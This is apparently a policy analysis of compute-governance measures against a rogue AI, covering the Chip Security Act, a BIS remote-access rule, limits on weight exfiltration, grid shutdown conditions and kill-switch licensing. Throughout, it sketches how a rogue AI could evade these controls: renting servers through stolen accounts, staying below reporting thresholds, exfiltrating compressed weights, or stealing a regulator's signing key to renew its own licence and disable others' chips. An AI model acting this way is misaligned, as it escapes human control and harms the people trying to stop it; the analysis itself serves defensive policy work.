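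Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, makes two good practical criticisms of a March version of the act. Inspections would be "periodic", so an owner who knew the date could move smuggled chips out of the building beforehand. And Commerce might not require improved checks until about four years after the act became law. The June text has the same weaknesses. It also provides only that Commerce's rule "may" require companies to report any chip that fails a check, whereas the March version obliged Commerce to include that requirement.

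The act would help against smuggling but would do little to support premise 4. A location check can confirm that a server is in Ohio, where it belongs, without revealing that a rogue AI is running on it. Barnett proposes combining the two ideas, so that a chip must continuously prove its location to work.

Barnett also wants governments to find existing stockpiles of AI chips and, if they ever decide to restrain AI, to gather every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres. A register of such clusters would be useful in an ordinary emergency too. Huizenga's text would allow Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would be the closest thing to such a register in American law. Keeping the record would be optional, and the act's requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, where Barnett says most AI chips are.

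### Checking who rents, and what leaves

Stricter identity checks on new cloud customers would not stop an AI that uses a stolen account. A cloud company might catch the AI by phoning any customer who suddenly rents 50 times as many accelerators as usual.

The American government has begun to regulate remote access, for a different reason. In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop companies from getting around limits on chip exports by renting the chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Data centres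 that already provided this much compute have 90 days to get a licence.

To comply, a data centre's operator needs to know where its largest customers and their parent companies have their headquarters. This is a step towards knowing who uses the machines, but the rule isn't designed to catch a rogue AI. It wouldn't cover one that rented servers through an account stolen from a small US customer.

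The threshold is also high compared with what a single AI needs to run. It is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. A customer could stay under it and still run 58 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

Stricter checks would burden honest customers. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a GPU server supplier, told Martin that the new rules had already affected customers in Malaysia who had passed proper screening. He still supported additional safeguards to weed out "the bad players".

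Protecting the weights would support premise 7 more directly, because a copy that never leaves the developer's servers can't run anywhere else. A fairly simple way to protect them is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. At 1 megabit per second, copying out a terabyte would take about 93 days. The same connection could still carry around 31,000 word fragments of text per second, enough for a group of servers to answer many customers. Compressing the weights would speed up a theft, but it would probably still take weeks, which would give the developer that long to notice. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a portable drive.

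The November rule also removed the export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The removal probably changed little in practice, because the Trump administration had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation containing the classification, according to Morrison Foerster. The government's latest controls now cover chips and leave the protection of weights largely to the companies. None of these measures can protect weights that a developer has already published.

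### Conditions on a power connection

A company usually needs permission to connect a large data centre to the grid, which gives governments a chance to set conditions. They could ask which companies will use the site, whether it will run leading AI models, and which of its computers hospitals or emergency services rely on. They could also require the owner to put those computers on a separate circuit, so that officials could cut power to an AI while keeping essential services running.

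The most useful condition might be a single control, tested every year, that shuts off the grid supply, the batteries and the generators together. The switches that Texas requires cut only the grid supply.

Several governments already attach conditions for reasons unrelated to AI safety:

- Singapore makes companies apply for a limited amount of new data centre capacity, and may offer more to projects that use innovative green energy.
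- The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year.
- In Québec, the public utility puts large cryptocurrency mines in a separate category. It can charge a customer differently if it finds that a connection meant for something else is being used for mining.

Québec's rule is the closest precedent because it depends on what the computers are calculating. A similar rule for AI would let officials know which sites to worry about, which would support premise 4. It would also support premises 5 and 6, since the owner would have agreed to the shutdown in advance and the equipment would be ready.

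But a company can build its own power plant, and grid rules are written for big sites. If one copy of a trillion-parameter model needs 10 kilowatts, including cooling, a site just below the European threshold could run about 50 copies without having to report anything. Utilities also know very little about AI, so another agency would have to judge whether the company's answers were true, and the company could change what it ran the day after the inspectors left.

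### Machines that the checks would miss

Engineers can't add a new security processor to a chip that is already in a rack, and most of today's accelerators could still be working in five years. New chips will matter more for training leading models. If the world's total computing power doubles every year and all new chips have licences, today's chips will make up about an eighth of it after three years, even if none fail. That would help anyone trying to control training, but the old chips could still run hundreds of thousands of copies of a finished model.

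Smuggled chips are a smaller group, but officials know least about them. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says that BIS has so few resources that cracking down has been almost impossible. Automatic checks are attractive partly because they would need fewer inspectors, but somebody would still have to check the paperwork, because a smuggler might obtain a licence through a front company.

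Consumer hardware will probably stay outside the system. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft of the Chip Security Act explicitly excluded it, and Huizenga's text doesn't require checks on chips that aren't designed or marketed for AI data centres. Gaming PCs would therefore be exempt, although they can run fairly capable models. A government licence in every gaming PC would affect a huge number of people to stop an AI that hardly any of them will ever encounter, and it is hard to imagine voters accepting that.

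Better methods will also shrink the clusters needed to train a dangerous AI. At the rates of progress Barnett cites, 37 chips or fewer could, three years from now, do the training that takes 1,000 today, so a register that covers only clusters of 1,000 or more would soon miss many clusters capable of it. Barnett accepts that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

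Governments could respond by lowering the threshold, limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or restricting research that makes training cheaper. Barnett also suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from large cloud companies. This would keep the chips where officials can find them, but universities and small firms would depend even more on a few large companies. That would be a serious drawback for a check that might only work for a few years.

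### Who could misuse the switch

In August 2025 Nvidia argued that its chips should not have kill switches. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company's view that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", because hackers could find and use it too. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose anything that might put off foreign customers, but the security argument is sound. A switch that could stop millions of chips would be a very valuable target for hostile governments and for an AI that is good at hacking.

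Supporters can answer that engineers could publish the licence's design so that outsiders could look for flaws, and that a plain location check can't stop a chip. However, publishing the design doesn't protect the regulator's signing key. An AI that stole the key could renew its own licence for ever. If the system also accepted immediate stop orders, the AI could switch off everyone else's chips, including those of the people trying to fight it. The regulator could split the key among several organisations, so that a thief would have to break into most of them.

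A government could also misuse the switch without any hacking. HotHardware suggests that reactionary regimes might shut down projects they didn't like. When the American government restricted Fable and Mythos, it relied on Anthropic to carry out the order, and Anthropic could argue about it in public. Officials who controlled the licences could stop the chips directly, and they could do the same to a company in Indonesia during a trade dispute.

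Foreign buyers would probably expect this and look for chips without a switch, so the switch would control fewer chips. This may be one reason for the limits in the Chip Security Act. The draft that CSIS describes prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Huizenga's June text has a weaker protection: nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch.

Several governments could share control of the licences, but they would have to choose a rule for renewing them. If every government had to approve each renewal, any one of them could switch off the others' AI. If one approval were enough, a government that was sheltering a rogue AI could keep it running. With five governments, requiring three approvals would avoid both problems. But if three of them couldn't agree to renew, every licensed chip would stop when its licence ran out. They could prevent that by renewing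 licences automatically unless three governments objected, but a deadlock would then leave a rogue AI running.
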